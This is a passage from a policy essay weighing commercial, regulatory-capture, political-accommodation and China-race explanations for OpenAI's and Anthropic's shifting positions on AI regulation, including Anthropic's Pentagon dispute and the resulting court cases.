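The claim that the companies are "just protecting their business" can mean different things. The simplest is that they want to avoid cost and delay. If so, they would praise regulation in general, accept voluntary arrangements, and fight specific duties that a regulator can enforce. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* finds this pattern in 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the federal AI Safety Institute while large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, a bill limited to a very narrow class of models. The example fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which cautiously supported the amended bill.

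A second version of this explanation is that caution helps the companies win customers and investors. According to Semafor, Amodei told Fortune that safety and commercial success go together because businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, made a similar argument in September 2026, but as an accusation. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length a post in which he told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending that their motive was purely altruistic. He said that they would face huge product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that after the Hugging Face hack customers wanted reliability more than raw power. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the calls for caution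 seemed meant to win over investors before the companies sold shares (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026).

The wish to reassure buyers can explain why a company takes safety measures and advertises them, but it is a weaker reason to ask for a law. Sacks pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without anyone's permission if they wanted to. He concluded that if they refused to act alone, they were after regulatory capture. But a law might still help if buyers trust a government-approved test more than a company's word, or if rivals would not slow down voluntarily.

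### The capture charge

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. In its classic form, a large firm asks for strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this on 14 October 2025. He said it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was principally responsible for a state "regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge after Amodei published his five principles for legislation on 30 November 2026, calling the proposed duties "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and saying they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*).

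Suppose a rule requires every developer to run a compliance programme with a fixed cost of $20 million a year. That is about 0.03 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $70 billion, a little more than Anthropic's reported run rate in August 2026, and 40 per cent for a start-up with revenue of $50 million. The large company comes out ahead if the rule drives away competitors that would have reduced its profit by more than the programme costs.

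Amodei replies that Anthropic's proposals exempt small companies. SB 53 exempts any developer with annual revenue below $500 million, as the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill confirms. Amodei says that Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption, and that it would gain nothing by damaging start-ups because tens of thousands of them are its customers. Kahn reports that in August 2026 Amodei went further and said that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. OpenAI has also asked in every period for rules that spare start-ups.

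SB 53 exempts the start-up in the example, so it pays nothing. A developer that has just passed the $500 million threshold would pay $20 million, or 4 per cent of its revenue, which is about 140 times the largest company's share. That disadvantage is real but hardly ruinous. The objection about small custom models also doesn't apply to Anthropic's framework of June 2026, whose thresholds for computing power, revenue and research spending would exclude nearly all of the businesses that Sacks had in mind. He would have a better case if Congress removed the thresholds or let them fall.

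The exemptions protect start-ups as developers, but many start-ups build on open-weight models, which large companies release for anyone to download and adapt. If testing requirements made such releases rarer, an exempt start-up could still have to pay for access to a model from a company like Anthropic. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks, and the effect on competition would depend on how a statute did that.

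Critics also suspect capture in the choice of evaluators. Hot Air claims that Anthropic has personal and financial links with much of the AI safety field, and that outside auditors would therefore in effect be its associates. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead CAISI, told the Associated Press that the companies were not asking for more oversight by that agency, and were promising to set their own audit terms and choose their own evaluators. His criticism fits the voluntary offers of that September better than the companies' requests to Congress. OpenAI had asked in June for compulsory CAISI evaluations, and Anthropic's framework would forbid financial ties and have evaluators assigned. Stosz now works for an evaluation firm, so he has both knowledge of the matter and a stake in it.

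The technology industry's history is some evidence against the classic charge of regulatory capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which itself opposes a central AI regulator, finds the industry "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. The charge can also serve the commercial interests of those who make it. *Reverse regulatory capture* gives that name to the tactic of alleging capture to defeat regulation, and investors in start-ups have an obvious reason to use it. Sacks could be right whatever his motives, but they deserve the same scrutiny as Amodei's.

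### What researchers have found about industry influence

Academic work on capture uses a wider definition than Sacks does. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, which includes rules that are too weak. The researchers held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts worried that companies would obtain weak regulation or none, and only three interviews touched on the use of rules against competitors. One of those experts said that companies were not seeking such rules because they had yet to commercialise their products, which the revenue figures show is no longer true. Another thought regulatory barriers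 were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

In the study, a former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want to turn what they already do into law, which costs them little and forces competitors to meet the same standard. This suggestion fits the record particularly well. The tests and audits that Altman proposed in 2023 were of this kind. By June 2026 OpenAI already had to comply with SB 53, so the similar laws it supported elsewhere would add little to what it already had to do.

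The interviews record what a small sample of outsiders believed, and the researchers recruited that sample partly through people they knew. The interviews also took place before most of the changes that need explaining. Most of the experts did not think AI policy had yet been captured. They named agenda-setting in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13 as ways companies influenced policy, so the study is better evidence about the companies' methods than about their motives.

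Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine how the language of safety can hold off regulation. They adapt the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technology that helps a firm avoid existing law and efforts to change future law. Their main example of the second is testing. Companies present their evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments but describe the science as too young to support binding rules. OpenAI called it "nascent" in 2023, and Amodei wrote in 2024 that this "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Research to improve the tests then takes priority, which delays legislation.

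The two positions are in tension, though a company can consistently hold that a test is good enough to guide its own decisions but not good enough for a court. Yew and Judge catalogue what such arguments can do. They do not claim that safety techniques fail to protect people or measure whether the arguments changed any law. Amodei's 2024 letter does not show whether the belief it expresses was honest or convenient, but his later conduct is more informative. If Anthropic had used the immaturity of the science only as an excuse, it would have kept using it, but in 2026 the company asked for compulsory tests.

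Two further studies looked for corporate influence in documents. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, used news articles about large international AI events. It identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage shows the influence that journalists noticed, which may not be the influence that mattered. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments to federal agencies on 40 AI matters. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, and universities, governments and civil society cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that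 companies capture regulators through public comments alone. However, citation counts can't detect private meetings or show which comments officials acted on.

### If money explains everything

An objection to the commercial explanation is that critics have used it to explain opposite positions. They said OpenAI was protecting its revenue both when it opposed binding rules and when it asked for them. If every position counts as evidence of greed, we can't tell from OpenAI's position whether greed motivated it.

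Asking which rules a company supports is more useful than asking whether it supports regulation. A law consists of many separate choices, and each of the three commercial motives would lead a company to favor different ones.

| Feature of the rule | To avoid cost and delay | To reassure investors and customers | To burden smaller rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of government | One light federal rule | One federal standard that buyers recognise | Whichever level is hardest for small firms |
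| Exemption for small developers | Indifferent | Indifferent | Against |
| Outside audits | Annual at most | Credible, but no more frequent than buyers want | Frequent and expensive |
| Power to block a release | Against | Acceptable if officials rarely use it | In favour, if large firms get approval first |
| Liability | A shield for firms that comply | A shield, unless it looks like evasion | A shield for approved models only |

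OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for exemptions for small developers, as the table row on small developers shows. This counts against classic regulatory capture, at least for start-ups. Amodei also admits to a defensive motive, saying in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that Anthropic does not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". And a company gives up little by supporting an exemption when the rivals that matter are Google, Meta and xAI.

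OpenAI's record mostly matches the first column. Its constant preference for federal rules is weak evidence, because a company sincerely worried about conflicting state laws would share it. The letter to Newsom is better evidence, because it proposed compliance through a voluntary agreement, which is a form of legal protection. The absence of a licence from OpenAI's 2026 requests is also better evidence.

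Anthropic fits the commercial explanation less well. The blocking power that Amodei wants would cover training and internal use as well as release. He also proposes a wait before a new model helps to build its successor. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's business plan depends on automating its own research, and that the company will lose to rivals if this fails. The wait would slow that automation. A purely commercial firm could accept this only if the rule held its rivals back too, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic insists on industry-wide limits. But in a post that Hot Air reproduces, Amodei announced that Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, when no law required its competitors to wait. Anthropic gave up that time without any assurance that its rivals would do the same. This does not rule out a commercial motive,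 because the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, which customers also value.

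## The third explanation: fitting in with the Trump administration

According to this explanation, frontier AI companies changed their policy positions to please federal officials. Those officials control much of what the companies need to make money, including military contracts, export licenses and permits for power lines. After Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, a company that wanted his goodwill had an obvious reason to stop asking for a licensing agency.

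This explanation overlaps with the commercial one, because favours are worth money. But if companies are accommodating the administration rather than avoiding the cost of the rules, their positions should depend on the views of whoever holds power more than on their finances and competitors, even for a rule that would cost them almost nothing.

### What the executive can give and take away

OpenAI asked for most of the rewards in this table in March 2025. The administration has since used or threatened several of the sanctions.

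| Area | Possible reward | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Federal contracts | Large agreements, quick security clearances | Cancellation, or a ban that also covers other contractors |
| Data centres and power | Fast permits, loans, a promise to buy computing power | Slow permits, no financial support |
| Exports | Fewer limits on selling chips and models abroad | Export controls on a company's model |
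| State laws | Support for preemption, lawsuits against states | Leaving the states free to legislate |
| Copyright | Official backing for training on protected works | No help in court |
| New models | A quick review before release | Delay, or a say over which customers get access |

Preemption is the least certain of the rewards because only Congress can grant it, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. The executive can use most of the other powers without a new law. It can do so quickly and against a single company, and a court may take months to decide whether it acted lawfully.

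### Favours, fear and opportunity

A company may agree with an administration because it wants favours. If so, we would expect it to tie its policy requests to those favours, and to become less enthusiastic once it receives them or they become unlikely. A company that agrees because it fears punishment has less reason to volunteer praise. It will avoid open disagreement, leave complaints to trade associations, and give way soon after a threat.

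A company may instead have seen an opportunity. It may have disliked binding rules all along, kept quiet while politicians favoured them, and spoken up once the White House agreed. This is not really accommodation, because the change of government affects what the company thinks is worth asking for but not what it wants. If this is what happened, there should be older evidence of the same wish, such as a letter opposing a bill, and the company should keep its position if politicians come to favour binding rules again.

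Google and Meta fit this description fairly well. Google told the Biden administration in 2023 that it did not want a new AI department, and both companies opposed SB 1047 before the 2024 election. OpenAI fits it less well. If OpenAI had always wanted the voluntary scheme it proposed in 2025, its 2023 request for licensing was insincere, which would itself need explaining. OpenAI also asked for mandatory rules in 2026, while Trump was still president and arguing for light regulation.

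### OpenAI's offer of March 2025

Lehane (2025) signed OpenAI's submission to the White House, which opens with a line from Trump's order of 23 January declaring it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global dominance". The first paragraph also quotes Vice President JD Vance. Lehane then agrees with the administration that AI creates "prosperity and freedom worth fighting for". Freedom becomes the theme of the document, which calls relief from state law the "freedom to innovate" and training models on copyrighted work the "freedom to learn".

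OpenAI's use of the order's vocabulary is weak evidence by itself, because OpenAI was answering a request that followed from the order, and a competent lobbyist would quote such an order to any president who had signed it. The proposals are better evidence, and they are less deferential than the opening. OpenAI wanted to keep the three-tier structure of the AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era limit on chip exports, but with more countries in the top tier. It also suggested remodelling the AI Safety Institute, another Biden creation, rather than closing it.

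However, OpenAI also used the submission to make many requests for help. It supported tax credits, loans and government guarantees to buy computing power, all of which it said the administration had already proposed. It asked for faster clearances for secret work and a quicker way through the federal security approval process, which it said took 12 to 18 months. It also wanted officials to weigh in on copyright litigation where "pro-innovation principles" were at risk.

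The submission's main proposal was that companies would let the government test their models on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" in return for an easier path to federal contracts and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. It gives SB 1047 as the example of such rules. In an interview carried by Insurance Journal, Lehane said that companies should have a reason to volunteer, namely that they "don't have to go through the state stuff". In Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, he said that the administration had been "incredibly accessible" and argued that state laws would undermine its goals.

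This is fairly good evidence of favour-seeking, because OpenAI itself linked its policy on testing to benefits the government could provide. It had already received a benefit of a kind in January, when Trump unveiled Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre venture between OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, and called it the largest AI infrastructure project in history.

But part of the offer predated the Trump administration. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 while Biden was president, so its desire for protection from state law did not depend on Trump. Lehane wrote that the copyright proposals updated OpenAI's earlier *Economic Blueprint* and that the rest derived from it. This is only weak evidence for the opportunity reading, because OpenAI first published the blueprint in January 2025, after Trump had won the election. The only part of the offer left for accommodation to explain is the insistence that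 federal testing be voluntary. Altman had asked for compulsory tests two years before, and no earlier document shows OpenAI asking a president for voluntary ones.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic disagreed with the administration more openly than its rivals did, and faced consequences for it. The first was an accusation of regulatory capture from Sacks in October 2025. Within days, Amodei replied in a more conciliatory tone with a statement on Anthropic's commitment to American leadership. He stressed the company's work for the Pentagon, praised Trump's AI plan and said he agreed with recent remarks by Vance. But he kept his position on regulation, defending SB 53 and Anthropic's opposition to a moratorium on state laws.

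The larger conflict was about military use of AI. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

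According to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, the Pentagon considered the two restrictions unnecessary because military policy or legislation already covered those uses. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defence, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

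Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began cutting ties within days.

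The lost Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, so each year was worth about 2 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The ban on dealing with military contractors was much more dangerous, because many large companies sell something to the military. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

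### The government's reasons

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions, had become more hostile through the press, and had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

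The government's supporters have made a more persuasive version of this argument. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, Fox News reported. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with Trump, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product on which missions depend. This concern is legitimate whatever the supplier's motives, because commanders need to be sure that their tools will work.

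That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to order the housing finance regulator to stop using Claude or to forbid an aircraft manufacturer to buy it for office work. Anthropic also presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. On 4 March, two days after his memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April senior White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos Preview.

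None of the official reasons concerned Anthropic's views on regulating AI developers, and neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned the subject in his announcement. The claim that it played a part comes from Amodei. In a memo to staff that later leaked, he said the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for failing to support Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for holding to its two restrictions. He may be right, but he was an angry party to the dispute. The episode clearly shows that the administration would punish an AI company for defying it, but it is much weaker evidence that the administration would punish one merely for asking Congress for stricter rules.

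Events in 2025 suggest that a company could disagree with the administration about regulation and still receive favours, at least until it also refused a military demand. In March, Anthropic asked for a statutory testing power that the administration had shown no interest in creating. It still received one of the highest federal approvals for cloud security in June, the Pentagon agreement in July, and a deal to supply all three branches of government in August.

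### The export restrictions of June 2026

In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that Anthropic and the government had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak has to be to cause alarm, and that one source thought a common standard might have prevented the controls. Biden's revoked order had required developers to share test results covering such weaknesses.

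The Pentagon had reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk at the start of the same month (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). Yet by 21 June Trump was saying that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he had reconsidered whether it was a threat (PYMNTS, 2026, *White House Says Anthropic No Longer Security Threat*). The restrictions did not last, and by July the government had approved, at least informally, the wide release of the latest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

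*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration that month as dictating which companies could use the two developers' new models. Officials, however, told Axios that the provisions of Trump's June order were voluntary and that the White House had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. Altman called the process "very productive". The accommodation explanation would predict this praise from a company that needs the same officials to view its next model favorably, but Altman may also have been sincere.

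A company that has been through such a process might prefer a statute, because written rules limit what officials can demand and also apply to rivals. Broad executive discretion could therefore lead a company to flatter the administration and ask Congress for binding law at the same time.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In the California case, Judge Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by acting from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and that it had not given Anthropic a fair hearing first. Her injunction against those measures is permanent.

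A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers manipulation by "any person", whereas the one in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority held that the "any person" statute requires no malicious intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon's concern reasonable because Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at one agency and because, on the government's account, Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. The dissenting judge would have required malice under both laws.

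The courts also disagreed about motive, and the difference between the statutes does not explain why. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The appeals court found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract negotiations. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) describes both findings. If Lin was right, other companies had reason to fear speaking out, but if the appeals court was right, they had reason to fear refusing a contract term, which has little to do with their positions on regulation.

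On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would let administrations "punish any company that falls out of favor" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts.

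### What Anthropic's refusal shows

Anthropic's record refutes the version of the accommodation explanation in which any company gives way once the executive branch can seriously hurt it. In February 2026, as the ultimatum approached, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). In June it asked for compulsory tests and for the government to have the power to block models. On 30 November, while the Washington designation was still in force, Amodei asked Congress to set a federal minimum that states could exceed and to keep companies liable for harm even when they had complied with it, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

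Anthropic yielded to the administration on tone, access and many contract terms, but not on what it asked legislators to do. It gave up most of its restrictions on military use, briefed officials on Mythos Preview before releasing it, and helped secure critical software at no charge to national security customers. After losing a preliminary ruling in April, it spoke of "working productively with the government". It later welcomed and signed the White House accord, and Amodei had a private dinner with Trump.

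A weaker version of the explanation is that every company feels the pressure but some will risk more than others. This is probably true, but it explains the companies' different choices only if something measurable identifies the cautious ones beforehand, such as how much of their revenue, financing or building programme depends on federal decisions. Otherwise, any company that gave way can be called cautious after the event. By that measure, OpenAI had strong reasons to be agreeable in March 2025, since it was asking for government help with data centres, power and copyright. But Anthropic was also exposed to pressure, and the measure would have to show that it had less to lose.

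The timing is a problem for the version of this explanation based on fear. The administration did not cut off Anthropic until almost a year after the March 2025 submissions, so companies writing them could only have guessed at what it might do. Once the danger was clear, OpenAI moved towards binding rules, whereas a company driven mainly by fear of punishment would probably have become quieter. The White House had become more interested in safety by June 2026, which makes OpenAI's move seem less bold, but the administration was still asking for voluntary measures when OpenAI asked for compulsory ones.

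One small piece of evidence suggests caution among Anthropic's rivals. In March 2026 four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in their personal capacities. The court's docket for that month lists no brief from OpenAI or Google itself. The companies may have been afraid, or may have seen no reason to help a competitor.

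### Accommodating the next government

Companies plan for longer than an election cycle, so they may try to please a government that has not yet taken office. This could explain both a move towards deregulation before Trump won in 2024 and a move towards regulation before the Democrats won Congress in 2026.

Anticipation predicts when a company should move as well as in which direction. As an invented example, suppose a company looks three years ahead, cannot please both parties, and sees a 60 per cent chance that a new government will take over in six months. It then expects 18 months under the new government (60 per cent of the remaining 30) and 18 under the present one (the first six, plus 40 per cent of the remaining 30). If both can help or hurt it equally, it has no reason to prefer either, and a small rise in the odds of a change should make it switch. A year earlier, with the same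 odds, it would have expected about 11 months under the new government and 25 under the present one, so it should have stayed loyal.

Almost any change of position comes before some election, so this explanation could fit almost any change unless we set the terms of the test first. We have to choose a forecast in advance, such as a betting market or an average of polls, and decide what odds would count as expecting a change of administration. We also have to fix how far ahead companies look. If the limit is six months, a change of position eighteen months before an election counts against the explanation. Finally, we have to use the incoming party's own earlier statements to establish what it wants, because it is too easy to infer this later from what the companies did.

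The prediction also depends on which part of the government a company is trying to please. A midterm election can change Congress, but it leaves the president in charge of contracts and export controls. A company anticipating the 2026 result should therefore have become bolder about legislation while remaining careful with the White House. The companies with the most to gain or lose from the next Congress should have moved first. Anticipation would be the wrong explanation for any company that moved before the election odds did, or that held its new position after the odds had turned against it.

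## The fourth explanation: the race with China

In early 2025, OpenAI, Google and several members of Congress cited competition with China as a reason for light regulation. When Senator Cruz announced the May hearing at which Altman testified, he said that America should beat China by out-innovating it, without European-style rules. Even if this argument is sound, it explains the companies' conduct only if they believed it and it changed what they asked for.

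### The four premises

The argument has four premises: Chinese developers are close behind American ones, regulation slows American developers down, Chinese developers will take the lead if that happens, and a Chinese lead would do more harm than lighter rules would. The first three are factual claims, while the fourth also depends on a value judgment.

There is good evidence that Chinese developers are close to American ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Stanford's AI Index, which tracked scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent in January 2024 and by 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in about a year, though part of that fall may have occurred because the test had become too easy to separate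 the best models. In 2026 the New York Times described Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as matching the top American models in several areas, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The lag in those areas is close to zero, but the description gives no figure in months and doesn't cover the other areas.

Some of this closeness may come from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of sending Claude 16 million queries from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (RTVI's *Эксперты призвали США запретить экспорт ИИ-чипов в Китай*). If the accusation is true, Chinese developers stay near the frontier partly by training on the answers of American models. Slower American progress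 would then slow them too, which weakens the third premise.

Whether regulation slows developers depends on the rule. A transparency law doesn't delay any models. A licensing requirement can delay a release, but the developer can usually keep improving the model in the meantime. Rules on training or internal use affect the race most. For example, if a company builds a new model every nine months and a rule makes it wait three months before using each model to build the next, it would complete three generations in three years instead of four.

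The third premise also depends on what holds Chinese developers back. Since 2023 China has required security assessments before companies offer generative AI to the public, and Abiri reports that the process delayed the search company Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months. But he also reports that most leading Chinese models later cleared it within weeks, and that the government dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules. Computing power is probably a bigger constraint than regulation. Abiri cites a 2025 estimate that the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China.

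No benchmark can settle the fourth premise, because people who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about how bad a Chinese lead would be compared with an AI catastrophe. Suppose, for example, that a rule raises the chance of a Chinese lead from 20 to 25 per cent and lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 4 to 2 per cent. The rule is then worth having if a Chinese lead would be less than 40 per cent as bad as the catastrophe.

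### OpenAI's submission of March 2025

OpenAI made the fullest statement of the argument by a frontier company in a submission to the White House on 13 March 2025. Less than two months earlier, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. DeepSeek reportedly spent only $6 million on training it, though the whole project probably cost far more. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote in the submission that R1's abilities were at best on par with those of several American models, but he considered it an important gauge of the competition and concluded that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

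He made five groups of requests and tied each of them to China.

| Subject | What OpenAI asked for | The connection with China |
|---|---|---|
| State law | Relief from state rules on frontier models for companies that join a voluntary federal scheme | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies, so Chinese ones gain |
| Export controls | Easier exports to friendly countries, continued strict controls on China, coordinated bans on Huawei's chips | The world should build on American AI before it builds on Chinese AI |
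| Copyright | Protection for training on copyrighted works, pressure on countries with stricter laws | Chinese developers will use the same works whatever the law says |
| Infrastructure | Public finance, faster permits, new transmission lines, priority orders for turbines and transformers | Global investors will otherwise fund projects that the Chinese Communist Party shapes |
| Government use | Faster security approvals, custom models trained on classified data | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration, security services and military |

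Export controls have the closest connection to the race with China, because limits on chips directly affect Chinese developers. On copyright, Lehane wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have unfettered access to data and American ones lack fair use. This is hard to believe, because the United States has ten times China's computing power.

He counted the burden of state laws on American companies among China's strategic advantages, but he named no state law that had slowed any of these companies, and SB 1047 had never taken effect. Anyone who accepts his argument should also reject the federal licence Altman proposed in 2023, since it too would burden American companies and spare Chinese ones.

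Except for the controls on China itself, every request in the table would have benefited OpenAI even if China had no AI industry. The export section also has a commercial side, since Lehane wanted officials to think of friendly countries as a market that American companies could serve.

### Was DeepSeek R1 the trigger?

OpenAI had long worried about China but changed its requests only in 2025. A sudden narrowing of the gap with China does not easily explain the change, because OpenAI published its *Economic Blueprint* on 13 January, before DeepSeek released R1 later that month. *OpenAI's new "blueprint"* (Axios, 2025) reported that the company was already asking for national rules to preempt a "state-by-state tangle", exports to allies, help with data centres and freedom to train on public information. Lehane was also warning that $175 billion waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure might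 go to Chinese-led projects.

R1's release can therefore explain the urgency of the March submission but not most of its contents. This explanation fits the copyright section best. In January, OpenAI had paired its request on training data with protection for creators against unauthorised digital replicas. In March, it presented the same request as a matter of national security and cited DeepSeek.

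The timing of the blueprint suggests another reason for the emphasis on China. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Star-Spangled AI* called the blueprint "one part policy and two parts politics" and described its conservative-friendly language as an attempt to win over the incoming administration. The group campaigns for AI regulation, but it also found many of the policy ideas sensible. OpenAI particularly needed political allies that month, because Musk, who was suing the company, was about to arrive in Washington with Trump.

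### The same rivalry as a reason for caution

Anthropic has cited the rivalry with China for as long as OpenAI has, but without concluding that domestic rules should be light. At the July 2023 Senate hearing where he asked for testing and auditing, Amodei also said that pausing AI development in America would only hand power to adversaries who do not share its values. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic supported the White House's aim of American dominance and warned that an energy shortage could push developers overseas. Abiri groups that submission with OpenAI's and Google's as a plea for regulatory relief, but this is only partly right, because Anthropic also asked for a statutory testing power.

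The two halves of Anthropic's position fit together because export controls can protect a lead, and a developer with a lead has time to be careful. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and a safety rule delays them by three. If chip controls delay Chinese developers by six, the American lead grows to nine months despite the rule. "Chips for Peace", published by Lawfare, proposes an international framework based on this reasoning. Member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe systems, and use controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting them.

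In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei asked for both domestic rules and three export bills (The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*). The Chip Security Act would require ways to check where exported chips are. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. It would give allies 150 days to adopt similar limits before the United States acted alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

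By then OpenAI was reasoning in the same way. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China* describes a policy blueprint in which OpenAI argued that an American advantage in chips lets developers pace their work responsibly and gives governments time to improve oversight. In 2025 OpenAI had cited America's narrow lead over China to argue against state regulation, but now it wanted to widen that lead to allow time for regulation.

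Doubts about whether the export controls work weaken this version of the explanation. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and Chinese companies have stockpiled chips and rented computing power abroad. The controls may still slow these companies, because even a company that uses chips efficiently could do more if it had more of them.

### Export controls as a test of sincerity

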